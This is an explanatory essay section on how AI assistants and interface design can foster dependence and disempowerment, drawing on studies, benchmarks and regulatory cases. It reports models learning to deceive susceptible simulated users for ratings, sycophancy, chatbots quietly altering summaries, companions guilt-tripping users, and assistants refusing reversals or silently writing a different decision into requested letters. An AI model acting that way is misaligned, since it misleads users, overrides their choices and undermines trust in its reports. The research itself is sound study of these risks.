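Training can favour dependence in a similar way, but less directly. People rate a reply soon after reading it, whereas the harm from relying on an assistant comes later. If Mira asks whether to pay a bill today, "yes, pay it" may please her more than an explanation of how to decide. After a hundred such answers she may have stopped deciding for herself, but no single rating will reflect this. If the provider also rewarded the system for accepted offers or return visits, training would favour dependence more strongly.

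In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models directly on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with the rest. Further safety training and automated checks helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the models were small and the users were simulated, the experiments don't show how often this happens in commercial products.

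In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users too much. The company said it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Developers now also train models on written descriptions of how they should behave, but human feedback is still central to training.

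### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The largest body of evidence from real users is about Anthropic's assistant, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic.

On one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might falsely convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above conservation when she doesn't really hold that view. Or she might ask it to write her public comment and then send what it wrote, even though it misstates her position.

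A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable one then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild and confirming a delusion as severe. For actions, regularly delegating significant decisions counts as moderate, and handing over many decisions in different parts of one's life counts as severe.

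Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones, and more than 95% were within one level. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because it counts a confusion between mild and moderate as agreement. The initial filter kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers warn against treating the results as precise estimates.

Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. The rates for value judgments and actions were lower but above one in 10,000. The researchers calculate that, at the rate for beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

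Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. Potentially distorted actions most often concerned personal relationships, followed by careers, but financial decisions were also fairly common.

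The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a personal crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Distortion potential generally rose with each factor, as did the share of those conversations in which distortion seemed to have actually occurred. The study was observational, so it can't show that the factors caused these increases.

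Users took an active part in most of these exchanges. Where the AI may have distorted users' beliefs, it did so mainly by agreeing with what they already thought, and it rarely made things up. With actions, users typically asked what to say or do, received a complete script, and seemed to use it with little change. Someone who asks for a script may be delegating freely. Because the scale for actions largely measures how much people delegate, even someone who had thought the decision through as carefully as Mira does in the comparison case might get a high rating. A high rating is a reason to examine a conversation, but it doesn't show that someone else made the user's decision.

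### Regret and approval

Signs of actual harm were rarer still. The researchers found evidence that 0.048% of conversations had distorted the user's beliefs and 0.018% the user's actions, but no evidence of distorted value judgments. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

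These figures probably underestimate the harm, because a user who regrets a decision may never return to tell the assistant. Most people whose beliefs had changed kept their new beliefs, even after acting on them and losing money or damaging relationships. So the absence of regret, like Mira's endorsement in the self-doubt case, is weak evidence that a choice was free.

Users also seemed to like many of these conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those with signs that beliefs had actually been distorted. The share was well below average for interactions with signs of distorted actions or value judgments, partly because those signs often included regret.

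Moderate or severe potential also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose even within the highest-risk subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the trend. The researchers could not identify the cause. People who give feedback may have become less typical of users, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

The approval ratings give some support to the worry about training. However, people rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. They may have liked the warmth or the practical help in a conversation, not the part that could mislead them.

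The researchers then tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would reward such behaviour. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, such as a user asking the assistant to make a moral decision for her, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. For each, they generated 32 replies and had the preference model choose from increasingly large sets of them. If the model rewarded disempowerment, it should have chosen disempowering replies more often as the sets grew.

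Disempowering replies did not become much more or less common. This is some reassurance that the preference model didn't amplify whatever users liked about these conversations. But the model also gave little protection, since it often selected a disempowering reply when a better one was available. The test used artificial prompts and a grader that sometimes rated near-identical replies differently, so it might have missed a small effect. It also didn't cover assistants trained directly on thumbs up or accepted offers.

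### People who want to defer

Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They don't treat deference as disempowering in itself. Children reasonably defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else has authority. Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering either. Someone who has GPS can lose the ability to navigate by the stars and still live by her values.

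Suppose an assistant learns during training to give Mira direct answers because she prefers them. If she prefers them because she has better things to do than compare savings accounts, the assistant has learned what she wants and provided it. But if she prefers them because earlier replies convinced her that she can't judge for herself, the training has helped create the preference it satisfies. She gives the same rating in both cases, so her approval alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

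Looking at one conversation at a time makes manipulation harder to detect. Sharma and colleagues did not follow users across conversations, so they would have seen each of the assistant's messages to Mira separately. Their scale classes biased information as a moderate risk, but a rater without Mira's bank records couldn't know what the messages left out.

### Whether models recommend AI over people

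An assistant could also encourage delegation by favouring AI when a user asks where to get help. The closest measurements are of how models respond to AI-written text. In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between items such as products and scientific papers from written descriptions. The models tended to choose items described by a language model over items described by a person.

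A model that prefers AI-written text may not prefer AI advisers, and assistants sometimes refer people to other sources of help. Sharma and colleagues describe heavily dependent users who avoided other kinds of support even though the AI had recommended them. To test directly for a bias toward AI advisers, researchers could give a model the records of two financial advisers and switch which one they describe as an AI. The model would show the bias if its recommendation followed the label instead of the record.

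The stakes are higher when the assistant recommends a wider role for itself. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) warn that highly advanced future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about how to use the word "manipulate", which no experiment can settle. The accounts also depend on facts about a system that researchers could establish.

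A provider could test whether training selected the messages for their effect by training two copies of an assistant that differ only in whether accepted offers count towards the reward. If only the copy rewarded for acceptance dwelt on users' mistakes, the effect on users would explain the habit, but if both copies did, the habit probably came from something else. Researchers could test for indifference by giving the assistant Mira's full records, asking for a balanced review, and comparing that review with what she received.

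Evidence about intention is harder to get, but flexibility would be a useful sign. If some users accept offers after criticism and others after praise, an assistant that chose whichever worked on each user would be adapting its method to a goal, much as the models in the 2024 experiments did when they picked out susceptible users, while one that criticised everyone would look more like it was following a fixed habit. Someone who thinks intentions require consciousness would not accept either result as proof. A provider's carelessness is easier to investigate, because its records should show what it tested, found and did next.

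None of these tests would show whether users simply like to defer. To find that out, researchers would have to follow users for months. They could randomly assign each user to one of the two copies, later explain how training had shaped that copy's messages, and ask whether the user still wanted the assistant to decide for them. If users of both copies chose to keep delegating at the same rate, the desire to defer would be the better explanation. If many more users of the copy trained on acceptance took their authority back, it would be hard to argue that the training had only given them what they wanted.

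## How much interface design changes what people agree to

Researchers can measure the effect of a sign-up screen more easily than the effect of training. They randomly assign people to different screens and count how many agree. The offer is the same and the groups are alike, so any large difference comes from the design.

In Mira's default case, the trading permission was already on when she opened the form, and whether such a permission can be her own depends on which account is right. Experiments can show how many agreements depend on the design of the screen, though not which account is right.

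### Designs that lead people to delegate

Several common dark patterns can get a user to give an AI system more authority than she otherwise would.

| Design | How it works | Example with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Power on by default | The permission starts in the "on" position | An email assistant arrives with permission to send replies as well as draft them |
| Repeated asking | The product asks again after each refusal | A phone assistant offers every morning to run the user's calendar, and the only answers are "yes" and "not now" |
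| Hidden refusal | Saying no takes more steps than saying yes | A shopping agent shows a large "Buy for me" button and puts "Ask me each time" behind "More options" |
| Bundled permissions | One click grants several powers | A travel agent asks for the user's calendar, contacts and saved card together, though she only wants it to search for flights |
| Emotional appeal | The wording makes refusal feel unkind or frightening | A budgeting assistant answers a request to switch it off with "Who will look out for you then?" |

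A user may never notice a default or a bundle, so she may not have authorised anything. When she faces repeated requests or emotional appeals, she knows what she is being asked for, and any fault lies in the pressure. Mira's default case combines a default, a bundle and a hidden option to refuse.

### An offer of identity-theft protection

The best-known experiments on dark patterns are in Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). In the first, nearly 2,000 American adults answered what looked like a survey about privacy. The researchers then told participants that they had been enrolled in an identity theft protection service, which would be free at first and then charge a monthly fee. As the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* explains, participants believed their own money was at stake, but nobody paid anything and the researchers told them the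 truth afterwards.

The control group saw two plain buttons, one to accept and one to decline. In the mild version, the buttons read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". To refuse, people had to open the second and choose a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. In the aggressive version, people who kept refusing also had to sit through pages about identity theft, each with a countdown timer, and then answer a confusingly worded question about whether they really wanted to decline.

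In the control group, 11.3% accepted the service, compared with 25.8% in the mild version and 41.9% in the aggressive one. (The law school's article says that the aggressive version more than quadrupled acceptance, but these figures give a ratio of 3.7.)

These rates also give a rough estimate of how many acceptances depended on the design. If about 11 people in 100 would have accepted on the plain screen, at least 56% of those who accepted in the mild version, and at least 73% in the aggressive version, would not have done so without the dark patterns. The shares would be higher if the pressure put off some people who would otherwise have accepted. The estimate applies to groups, so it can't identify which individuals the design steered, and their clicks can't either, because everyone who accepted clicked the same button.

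Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated ones. The mild version more than doubled acceptance without annoying people as much as the aggressive version did. A company that wants agreement without complaints therefore has reason to prefer mild designs, and a regulator that waits for complaints will probably miss these designs.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the designs separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making refusal laborious worked best. Loaded wording and claims about what other people had chosen worked moderately well, and urging people to act now did not help. In both experiments, the price of the service made no real difference to acceptance once dark patterns were present. If the same is true of permissions, the $2,000 limit on Mira's form in the default case may be poor evidence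 of how much she was willing to risk, because she might have signed just as readily at $5,000.

The offer was unusual because it came from university researchers, whom participants may have trusted more than a company, and because protection from identity theft sounds harmless. But a field experiment on cookie consent found that the same kinds of design had the most influence. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly varied the cookie banners on the websites they visited. Hiding options behind an extra click had the largest effect, and changing the banner's look had smaller effects.

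### Whether noticing a dark pattern protects people

Warnings might be enough to protect people if they could resist any dark pattern they noticed. In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 406 people in the UK, matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants looked at ten screens based on real services, nine of which contained dark patterns. They had 10 to 40 seconds for each screen, then had to describe anything that might influence a user and why the company had put it there.

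Most participants (59%) correctly identified the dark patterns on at least five of the nine screens, but some designs were much easier to spot than others. On a hotel page warning that rooms were selling fast, 84% identified the dark pattern, and 71% did so on a screen with a button that shamed users for declining. On the two screens with options already selected, only 40% and 38% did. On a screen that bundled several consents together, 14% fully identified the problem and another 36% partly identified it. Preselected options and bundled consents are the designs most likely to lead users to grant authority without knowing it, and they were among the hardest to spot. Participants also knew they were looking for something, so people who are just trying to open an account would presumably notice less.

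One screen asked users to turn on face recognition and described how it could protect them from impostors. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues class this as loss-gain framing, which presents the benefits of an action and leaves out its risks. One participant thought the screen was "just explaining the benefits". The messages in Mira's self-doubt case are one-sided in the same way.

After seeing explanations of each dark pattern, participants rated how likely it was to influence them. Those who had identified more patterns thought themselves somewhat less likely to be influenced. But general awareness that websites influence their behaviour made little difference to their ratings, and participants worried more about other people than about themselves. These ratings are self-assessments, so they are weak evidence that spotting a dark pattern protects anyone.

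A later experiment measured behaviour instead. Matthew Kugler, Lior Strahilevitz and two co-authors built a convincing imitation of a streaming service and asked more than 1,700 people to sign up for it, according to the University of Chicago Law School. The sign-up process included six privacy choices. Half the participants were told to protect their privacy as much as possible, and the other half chose as they normally would. Some saw screens that asked them to reconsider private choices, made important information less prominent, set the less private option as the default or required extra clicks to refuse. Several of these designs led people to give up more privacy, including those told to protect it.

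The experiment undermines the view that people who care about a choice will look after themselves. Mira could care a great deal about who controls her savings and still miss the switch. The experiment doesn't show that detection is useless, because having a goal isn't the same as recognising a trick.

*A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns* (Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty, 2026) found that dark patterns consistently change behaviour, though the size of the effect varies widely. Protective measures outside the interface have mostly failed. The effect was rarely significantly linked to personal characteristics such as age, so the effect of education in Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment may not hold in general. This is a reason to change the interface instead of giving special warnings to people who seem vulnerable.

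### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot can steer people through what it writes as well as through buttons and menus. *DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 language models with 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of undesirable behaviour. One was "user retention", such as encouraging a user to see the chatbot as a friend. Another was "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text while claiming only to rephrase or summarise it. The others were favouring the developer's own products, flattering users, claiming to be human-like and producing harmful content.

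Other language models graded the replies and found at least one of these behaviours in 48% of them on average, ranging from 30% to 61% depending on the model tested. Sneaking was the most common, appearing on 79% of the prompts designed to test for it, and flattery was the least common, at 13%. Sneaking could matter a good deal for delegation, because if Mira asks an assistant to summarise the permission form and it leaves out the words "without asking you each time", she may read the summary carefully and still misunderstand what she is signing.

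The overall rate in *DarkBench* should be read with caution. The prompts invited bad behaviour, so the rate doesn't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. It also counts harmful content, which isn't a way of steering anyone, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Most importantly, *DarkBench* measured what models wrote, not whether it changed anyone's decision.

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a language model play the user on six companion apps. After a short conversation, the model sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. Others pressed the user to answer a new question or ignored the goodbye. The share of such manipulative replies ranged from none on Flourish, a wellbeing app,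 to 59% on PolyBuzz. The gap suggests that companies can build companions that don't pressure people to stay.

In experiments with about 3,300 US adults, an app's manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The ratio probably makes the effect sound larger than it is, since few people keep talking after an ordinary goodbye. The tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers in the long run.

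Staying in a conversation matters much less than giving up control of one's savings. But a user who wants to revoke a permission may have to tell the assistant, and the assistant could respond in the same way. In the self-doubt case, Mira apologises to her assistant for small purchases, so a reply that sounded hurt might be enough to stop her from revoking the permission.

Dark patterns also influence AI agents that operate a browser for the user. *SusBench* (2025) inserted dark patterns into 55 real consumer websites and tested five of these agents. Both the agents and human participants were especially susceptible to preselected options, tricky wording and hidden information, and they resisted more obvious designs better. If Mira sends an agent to open an account for her, it may accept the same trading permission she would have missed, and then nobody would have decided to grant it.

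### Enforcement over AI features

The clearest case involving an AI feature is Microsoft's addition of its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365 subscriptions. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, alleges in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* that since 31 October 2024 Microsoft had told about 2.7 million subscribers that they could either accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. They had a third option, the "Classic" plan, which kept the old price and left Copilot out.

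According to Capital Brief's *ACCC takes Microsoft to court for misleading 2.7m Microsoft 365 subscribers*, the price of the Personal plan rose 45%, from A$109 to A$159 a year. Customers saw the Classic plan only after they had begun to cancel. This is a strong form of hidden refusal, because only people prepared to lose the service found the option.

The ACCC believes many customers would have chosen Classic if they had known about it. JURIST's *Australia Competition and Consumer Commission sues Microsoft for misleading consumers* (2025) reports that the ACCC wants penalties, consumer compensation and court orders against Microsoft. In November 2025, Microsoft apologised to subscribers and offered refunds to those who moved to the cheaper plan. As of December 2026, the case still appears to be before the Federal Court. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened its own investigation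 into the price rises and the Classic plan in July 2026, according to Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026).

The US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, and to give customers a clear button for declining Prime.

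Both disputes are about what people paid for, and neither involved a system acting for a customer. They still offer a model for Mira's default case, because much of the evidence is in the screens. Refunds would be a less complete remedy for her, since a bank can return a fee more easily than it can undo months of trades.

In Planet49 (2019), the EU's highest court held that a box ticked in advance does not count as consent to cookies. It would be odd if a pre-set switch counted as consent to trading someone's investments. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise distort their choices, but a bank's own sign-up form probably isn't an online platform. Even where the Act applies, a regulator has to explain why a given design breaks it. *Dark Patterns and the EU Digital Services Act* (2026) tries to help by matching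 59 known dark patterns to the Act's three types of violation.

### Whether every screen needs a default

Designers often defend defaults by pointing out that every setting needs an initial value. A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that a design steered people. Farronato and colleagues found that users accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the banner had no dark patterns. Some of the bank's customers would likewise turn on the assistant's trading permission if the form left it off by default.

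This is a good defence of choices about layout, but it doesn't justify turning on the assistant's power to trade by default. The bank could show two empty boxes, "let the assistant trade" and "ask me first", and refuse to continue until the customer ticks one. A form can't ask about everything, because people who face too many questions stop considering them. So the bank should ask only about the powers that matter and choose sensible defaults for the rest.

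For those other settings, starting with the switch "on" isn't equivalent to starting with it "off", though both defaults take advantage of inattention. Mira controlled her own money before she opened the form. If the switch starts off and she overlooks it, she keeps that control, which doesn't require her permission. If it starts on and she overlooks it, the assistant gains authority she never meant to give.

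Even an "off" default can leave her paying late fees because she never found out that the assistant could prevent them. The better default also depends on what the setting does. A setting that makes the assistant ask before unusual payments should be on by default, since it keeps the decision with her.

Protective defaults don't make people decide, either. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues discuss experiments by Graßl and others with "bright patterns", which use the techniques of dark patterns to steer people towards privacy, for instance by preselecting "Do not agree". People who saw them felt a lack of control, as one might expect if bright patterns also work on unreflective behaviour. If Mira never notices that trading is off, she hasn't chosen to manage her own investments, just as she hadn't chosen to delegate them when it was on. The "off" default is better because her failure to choose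 does less harm.

### Defaults that people keep and defaults they reverse

Some defaults are good guesses about what people want. A bank could test its own default by turning the trading permission on at the start for a random half of its new customers and off for the rest. Suppose 70% of the first group and 20% of the second end up with it on. If nobody reacts against the default, about 20 customers in 100 want the permission enough to turn it on, 30 dislike it enough to turn it off, and the other 50 keep whichever setting they started with.

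The bank could then send everyone the same notice stating whether the assistant can trade, listing any trades it has made, and offering two equally prominent buttons. If most of those 50 customers keep the permission once they know about it, the "on" default saved them some trouble. If most turn it off, the default gave the assistant a permission they would have refused.

Turning the permission off is better evidence of what someone wants than leaving it on. Some people who leave it on ignore the notice, and others take the default as the bank's advice or invent a reason for a choice they never made, as participants in the choice-blindness experiments did. The group whose permission was off by default can be used as a check. If about 40% of each group end up with the permission on, the default no longer matters and the remaining permissions probably reflect what people want. If the figures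 stay at 65% and 25%, the default still determines the result for many people.

People don't object to every design that influences them. Of the nine dark patterns in Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues' survey, participants rated autoplay, which starts the next episode of a series automatically, as the most likely to influence them, yet it was the only one they found acceptable on average. They were most critical of a screen that hid information and used confusing wording when someone wanted to close an account. Viewers may accept autoplay because they can see it working and stop it with a click, and because many of them want the next episode anyway. If a trading permission is buried in a form, the customer can't see it working or stop it with a click. She may not want it, and she may discover it only after a loss.

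Microsoft's refund offer came fairly close to the notice described here, because it told subscribers about an option they might have missed and let them change their minds without losing money. If a large share moved to the Classic plan, that would support the ACCC's belief about what subscribers would have chosen. A small share would be harder to interpret, because some subscribers may have come to like Copilot after a year of using it and others may never have opened the email.

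## Delegation over time and under competitive pressure

In the comparison case, no pre-set switch or one-sided message steered Mira, and on almost every account her permission was her own when she signed. But the permission has no end date. Suppose the assistant still manages her money five years later. Nobody has tampered with her, the form or the assistant, but she has forgotten how to do the job herself, and her bank has closed the branch where a person could help her. It is no longer obvious that the assistant acts on her free decision.

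Faden and Beauchamp's conditions apply to the act of authorising, so her permission still counts as informed consent, at least to what she understood when she gave it. Under theories of manipulation, she was not manipulated, because nobody influenced her wrongly. Reflective endorsement and performance can be checked again at any time, and the results may have changed.

### Selling oneself into slavery

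John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person should not be free to sell himself into slavery. Mill thought others should normally not interfere in a person's own affairs, because a voluntary choice is evidence that the chooser finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. Someone who sells himself gives up all his later choices in a single act, so his remaining a slave is no evidence that he wants to be one.

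Santa Clara University's *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* applies this argument to people who voluntarily come to depend on AI for both what they want and how they get it. It holds that others owe these people a duty to stop them, as they would stop someone from selling himself into slavery. The argument does not readily apply to a case like Mira's, because she can revoke the permission. Mill also thought contracts about money might be an exception that could bind people with no right to withdraw.

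Still, a loan contract fixes what the borrower owes, whereas Mira's permission lets the assistant keep making decisions for her. In that respect, her permission is more like a contract for personal services. Mill reports that Wilhelm von Humboldt wanted the law to enforce such contracts only for a limited time, which would be a good reason to put an end date on her permission.

Mill's argument also suggests how to interpret a permission that nobody has withdrawn. Mira must realistically be able to leave the assistant for her staying with it to be evidence that she wants it.

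### Binding one's later self

People sometimes have good reason to restrict their own later choices. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person states how she wants doctors to treat her if she becomes too ill to decide. Some people with bipolar disorder use one to ask doctors to treat them during a manic episode even if they object at the time. They may know from experience that mania makes them refuse help and spend their savings, and that they regret it afterwards. On one view, doctors who follow the directive respect the patient's autonomy, because the refusal comes from the illness.

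The main objection to following the directive is that the person refusing the treatment is the one who has to undergo it. She may also have changed her mind for reasons unrelated to her illness. The case for following the directive is therefore strongest when she has had such episodes before and described the signs in advance, and someone independent confirms that those signs are present.

Mira's permission has none of these features. She doesn't expect to become incapable of judging, and if she wants control of her investments back in three years, it may well be because she has learned something, so her later decision should normally prevail. She could still bind herself in a narrow way, for instance by telling the assistant to wait 24 hours before carrying out any share purchase she orders after midnight. A delay is better than a refusal here because she can still buy the shares.

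*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because the programmer wanted to learn how the parts fitted together. When the programmer later asked for complete code anyway, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted.

### When an assistant holds users to their past

The rest of Yang's study concerns assistants that do this without permission. Over many exchanges, an assistant can form a picture of a user and what she wants. Yang calls it "relational schema lock-in" when the assistant lets that picture override her current instruction. In one of 118 public reports Yang collected, a user asked for one last image prompt. The assistant listed the user's earlier "final" attempts that day, called them procrastination and refused. Yang selected these reports, so they can't show how often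 this happens.

Yang then tested six language models. Each talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. Depending on the run, the executive stayed sure of the decision, wavered, or came to regret it. The executive then reversed course and asked for a message that either offered Alex the job back or announced a search for someone else.

The models supplied a usable message in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 of 45 and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When the same requests came with no earlier conversation, the five models tested fulfilled all 130, so the earlier conversation caused the lower rate. When models did comply, 36% of the messages contained unrequested changes, mostly to soften them. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies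 provided that email, while 45 withheld it and 36 provided one announcing a pause or delay instead.

An assistant that asks an executive why she changed her mind is doing what a good colleague might do, especially since the simulated executive gave no reason. Quietly writing a different decision into the email is much harder to defend.

Yang recruited 360 US adults for an imaginary $10,000 investment. Participants worked with an assistant to write a letter recommending the investment to others. After the main backer pulled out most of its money, all the participants chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies and randomly assigned participants to one of six versions.

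| The assistant's reply | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a letter that only suspended the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter as asked | 88% | 0% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 61% | 0% |
| Questioned or opposed the decision (three versions) | 47–60% | 0% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without saying so | 12% | 75% |

People who received the suspension letter thought their assistant had questioned their decision no more than the obedient assistant had. The 75% needs careful reading, though, because even when the assistant simply complied, 43% of participants said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment. Many therefore had little attachment to the decision the scenario had given them. The 11 people who sent the suspension letter and afterwards said they wanted to cancel are clearer evidence.

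Yang studied single long conversations, and assistants that remember a user for years may behave differently. But the results suggest that users can't reliably revoke delegation if doing so depends on the assistant carrying out the request. If Mira told her assistant to sell everything and stop trading, it might only pause, and she might not notice. Users should therefore have an off switch that works without going through the model.

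### How a permission outgrows its origin

A permission can also come to cover more than it did at first. When Mira signed, "investments" meant a few funds. Later the provider added products and she connected her pension, and each step seemed too small to need much thought. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people who use AI for low-stakes tasks come, through habit, to use it for more valuable ones, so its use can spread without anyone pushing it.

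She may also lose the ability to do the job herself. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, cite a field experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students. Those who had used an unrestricted AI system scored 17% lower in maths once they no longer had access. A version that helped students solve problems without giving them solutions did little or no harm. Contractor and Reyes (2026), however, found in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that undergraduates who learned a new topic with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, partly because they spent less time writing and more time looking for information. The gain persisted a week later.

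How people use the AI probably explains much of the difference. Delegation is closer to the case where the AI supplies the solutions, since Mira delegates so that she doesn't have to do the work. However, neither experiment followed people for years or tested whether they could manage money.

When people lose a skill by delegating a task, taking the task back becomes a worse option. Suppose again that an update cuts the assistant's accuracy on bills from 95% to 70%. When Mira could get 75% right herself, she had reason to take the bills back. If five years without practice have reduced her accuracy to 60%, she does better by staying with the assistant, although she is worse off than if she had kept doing the bills herself. She can reach this outcome, which she would not have chosen, even though she makes the best choice available to her at each date.

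This alone doesn't make her unfree. Most people couldn't grow their own food, but they don't feel controlled by supermarkets, because they can go to another one. Mira is in a similar position if she can switch to another assistant or a human adviser. The loss is more serious when nearly everyone has lost the skill. Mill warned that if a state bureaucracy absorbed all the practical talent in a country, the public would lack the experience to check what it did. He also thought people should sometimes do a job themselves even if officials would do it better, because doing it exercises their judgment.

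### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

*Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) proposes conditions that apply for as long as a delegation lasts. It suggests indicators for each condition but does not claim to reduce legitimacy to a single score.

| Condition | What it requires | What an auditor can check | What is harder to check |
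|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The user decides what to delegate and can change or revoke it | Separate permissions, a working off switch | Whether she understood them |
| Bounded scope | The system's authority has clear limits | Spending caps, lists of permitted tasks | Whether the limits match what she had in mind |
| Intelligible oversight | She can reconstruct what the system did and why | Logs and summaries | Whether she can follow them |
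| Contestability | She can interrupt, revise or refuse its actions | Override and rollback functions | Whether she would use them in time |
| Preservation of practical capacities | She stays able to supervise and judge | Periodic reviews, requests for confirmation | Whether she still has the ability |

The first four conditions are fairly measurable. An auditor can inspect the features, then ask ordinary users to list what the assistant may do and time them as they try to stop it.

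The proposed indicators for the fifth condition are weak. They show that the product asks people to stay involved, but a confirmation is poor evidence that anyone exercised judgment, since most testers of a coding agent approved even a dangerous command. A better measure would have a sample of customers manage a practice account without help when they sign up and again each year, and compare them with similar people who never delegated. This would be expensive but not especially difficult.

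It is less clear how much ability to require. Mira might be glad to forget how to compare savings accounts, and it would be odd to call her delegation illegitimate for that reason. Mateescu accepts that people often need to delegate and asks that they have continued opportunities to understand and take part. A reasonable minimum is that Mira can notice when something has gone badly wrong and hand the job to someone else.

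Mateescu's conditions would rule out the default case, since authorisation can't come from a default setting. The self-doubt case could pass the first four conditions, because Mira gives clear, limited and revocable permission. It arguably fails the fifth, although Mateescu is concerned with judgment that weakens through disuse, not through months of discouraging messages.

### Delegating because rivals do

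A delegation could meet all five conditions and still not feel like a choice. Suppose a freelance bookkeeper usually answers clients within a day, and her rivals' AI agents answer within a minute. She would rather write her own replies, but she is losing work, so she lets an agent write to clients in her name. Nobody has pressured her the way a physician might pressure a patient, and her rivals may not know she exists.

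Bursztyn and colleagues measured this kind of pressure among parents of teenagers. They asked how much parents would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Real purchases depended on the answers. Parents would pay over 60% more if 80% of teenagers used AI than if 20% did.

The researchers also told a random half of one sample, 993 US parents, that students with access to AI had later done nearly 20% worse without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, but they would pay about as much as the others. They were more likely to favor a collective rule, however, with 57% saying they would prefer a world in which no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

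In follow-up experiments, higher use by other teenagers didn't make parents think the AI was better, which suggests that they weren't just treating its popularity as a recommendation. Fear of falling behind doesn't fully explain their choices, though. Chicago Booth reports that only about 20% of parents who supported a ban but let their own child use AI gave that reason. The parents were also buying a study aid for someone else, so the results are only indirect evidence about how people delegate their own decisions.

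*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models how competition could trap firms in the same way. A firm saves an amount *s* for each job it automates, but the lost wages reduce spending by ℓ, and *N* competing firms share that loss equally. In the simplest version, a firm gains by automating whenever *s* is greater than ℓ/*N*, but if all the firms automate, they all lose when *s* is less than ℓ. Suppose *s* is $30,000, ℓ is $50,000 and there are ten firms. A firm that automates one job saves $30,000 and loses $5,000 in sales. If all ten do so, each saves $30,000 but loses $50,000 in sales, leaving it $20,000 worse off. Each firm gains by automating whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement to hold back would fail.

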